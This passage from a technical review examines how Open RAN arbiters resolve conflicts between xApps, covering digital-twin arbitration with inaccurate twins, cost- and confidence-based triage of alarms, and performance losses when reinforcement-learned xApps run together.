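Hashemi Natanzi and Tang gave both agents simple rules so that any instability would come from the structure of the interaction and not from a complicated policy. They expect the arbiter's guarantees to hold however an agent makes decisions, and plan to test this with a learned policy.

The feasibility guarantee should hold for any agent, because the arbiter checks every change. The guarantee that the system will settle is weaker. Suppose a learned agent raises the protected slice's quota from 22 to 24, lowers it back to 22 ten seconds later and keeps repeating this. The quota never settles, yet every proposal passes all three checks: the quotas stay below the cap of 48, the agent waits more than eight seconds between changes, and each change is larger than 1 block.

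The proof sketch rules this out by assuming that every accepted change is an improvement. The arbiter does not check that assumption, and a learned policy may violate it.

### Testing commands in a digital twin

An arbiter can also predict a command's effect before sending it. COMIX, a system for xApps that control transmission power, tries the competing commands in a digital twin and chooses the one with the best predicted result. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* reports that COMIX's xApps were trained by reinforcement learning. Cinemre and colleagues object that testing every command could take too long and that the method depends heavily on the twin's accuracy.

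Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, measured the effects of errors in the twin. They simulated seven cells in which one xApp always requested a transmission power of 10 dBm (0.01 watts) and another always requested 46 dBm (about 40 watts). The arbiter could choose either value or one of 19 levels in between. Its score was total throughput minus a penalty for power use.

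Total throughput fell when transmit power was about three-quarters of the way up the scale, because the signal interfered with neighbouring cells, and partly recovered near the maximum. An arbiter that averages requests could therefore choose a level that gives less throughput than either xApp's requested level would.

The researchers made the twin overestimate the neighbouring cells' power. Their arbiter compares each predicted score with the actual one and keeps a running average of the error, in which the latest error counts for 30%. If the average reaches 1, the arbiter stops using the twin and returns to the command that has worked best so far. For example, if the error rises from 0 to 3 and stays there, the average is 0.9 after one step and 1.53 after two, so the arbiter switches at the second step.

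With an error of 10 decibels in the neighbours' power, an arbiter that always relied on the twin scored 11.19 points below the best possible result, with a total throughput of about 53 Mbit/s. An arbiter that checked the twin scored 0.55 points below the best possible result, with a throughput of about 64 Mbit/s. When the operator gave more weight to saving energy, the two performed about equally well, because the twin's error happened to push the power towards a good level.

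The test favoured the new arbiter in several ways. The twin was perfectly accurate for the first ten steps, which let the arbiter find a good command to fall back on. The best power level then stayed the same, so that command did not become outdated. The researchers also chose the threshold of 1 because it gave the best results in the same experiments. Most importantly, the two xApps made fixed requests regardless of the arbiter's decisions, so the experiment could not produce a feedback loop like the one in the AURA study.

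As Belter and Głąbowski point out, even when a digital twin accurately predicts what a command is likely to do, someone still has to decide whether that result is acceptable under current conditions.

### Triage of alarms

Detectors can report more conflicts than an operator needs to resolve. Triage sorts them into conflicts to ignore, to postpone and to resolve immediately.

Wadud and colleagues tested their confidence-based triage of opposing power requests in a simulated network with 13 base stations and 117 phones. The triage allows for prediction errors.

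| Method | Throughput | Energy used | Signal too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out all commands | 68.4 Mbit/s | 4,513 joules | 92.8% |
| Always favour the stronger signal | 76.8 Mbit/s | 4,426 joules | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.2 Mbit/s | 4,396 joules | 58.2% |

Triage did best on all three measures, though the signal was still too weak more than half the time. It is unclear why Triage did better than fixed priority, which already blocked every conflicting request to reduce power.

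Wadud and colleagues report 30% fewer interventions than with fixed priority. But postponing a conflict also holds back the request for less power. If postponed conflicts count as interventions, the reduction is less than 5%.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, instead estimate whether the benefit of intervening in a conflict outweighs drawbacks such as extra messages and delays. They simulated four xApps, including a learned policy for handing phones over between cells. On average, their method postponed 66.8% of conflicts, resolved 19.8% and ignored 13.4%. The table compares it with two simpler rules, using the method's own estimates of net benefit.

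| Rule | Interventions per run | Net benefit per intervention | Net benefit per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervene | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Intervene if the benefit exceeds the cost | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |
| Triage | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |

Triage had the highest benefit per intervention because it intervened only in the clearest cases. It had the lowest benefit per conflict of the three rules, and that measure matters more if the operator wants the best overall result. It made nearly half of its interventions only because it had postponed the conflict twice. The researchers did not measure how the decisions affected throughput, delay or energy use, so the figures show only how the rules compare if the cost estimates are right.

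### Experiments with learned xApps

Few of these experiments tested conflicts between learned controllers, and none of those in the table did so with a real radio.

| Experiment | Controllers | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority with three phones | Two rule-based xApps | Real radio |
| Slices and guarantees with five phones | Rule-based xApps | Real radio |
| Prediction from separate profiles | Two rule-based xApps | Emulated radio |
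| AURA | Two rule-based agents | Real software, simulated radio |
| Inaccurate digital twin | Two fixed requests | Simulation |
| Confidence-based triage | Requests to raise or lower power | Simulation |
| Cost-based triage | One learned xApp and three others | Simulation |
| Scheduler | Two learned xApps and a learned scheduler | Simulation |

The scheduler study by Cinemre and colleagues is the most direct test of learned policies. They simulated four radio units serving 16 moving users. One xApp learned to set transmission power, and the other to assign groups of resource blocks to users. Both aimed to transmit as much data as possible, so their goals did not conflict.

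Cinemre and colleagues trained each xApp separately for 100,000 episodes, with the resource controlled by the other xApp divided equally. Running both together reduced performance in every condition they tested. The loss was 5% with light traffic and slow-moving users, and 16% with heavy traffic and fast-moving users. They explain that the power xApp might assign power to blocks that had not been assigned to any user, or the other xApp might give a user many blocks that had little power.

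One would also expect this from distribution shift. Each policy had learned to act while the other resource was divided equally, which was no longer true when both policies ran together. The experiment does not show how much of the loss came from unfamiliar states and how much from the lack of coordination.

To reduce the loss without retraining the xApps, the researchers trained a scheduler to choose which ones to run, based on the amount of traffic and the users' average speed. They tested two versions:

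- The first could run either xApp or both. If it switched one off, that xApp's last settings stayed in force. This version did better than running both xApps all the time, but worse than running either one alone.
- The second could also replace either xApp with a simple rule that divided the resource equally. This version did best of all and outperformed each xApp running alone.

The first scheduler could have matched a single xApp's result by running only that xApp from the start, so its training evidently did not find the best available schedule. The second scheduler could return to an equal division, the condition in which each policy had trained. Its success suggests that an arbiter for learned policies should be able to choose a simple alternative as well as any of the policies.

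The study complements AURA because the controllers were learned, but it tests a different kind of conflict. The xApps controlled different settings, and the researchers measured the amount of data transmitted, not whether the settings oscillated. Neither study shows what happens when two learned policies react to each other through a delayed feedback loop.

Other researchers have trained xApps together. In team learning, the xApps share their intended actions during training so they can learn to cooperate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, reports that cooperative learning significantly outperforms independent training in changing O-RAN environments. But the xApps' suppliers would have to cooperate, and Cinemre and colleagues note that sharing actions takes more communication as the number of xApps grows.

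Another approach, xApp distillation, trains a single neural network to combine the policies of several existing xApps. Suppliers don't have to train their xApps together, but the method needs a lot of recorded data, and the operator may have to repeat it when network conditions change.
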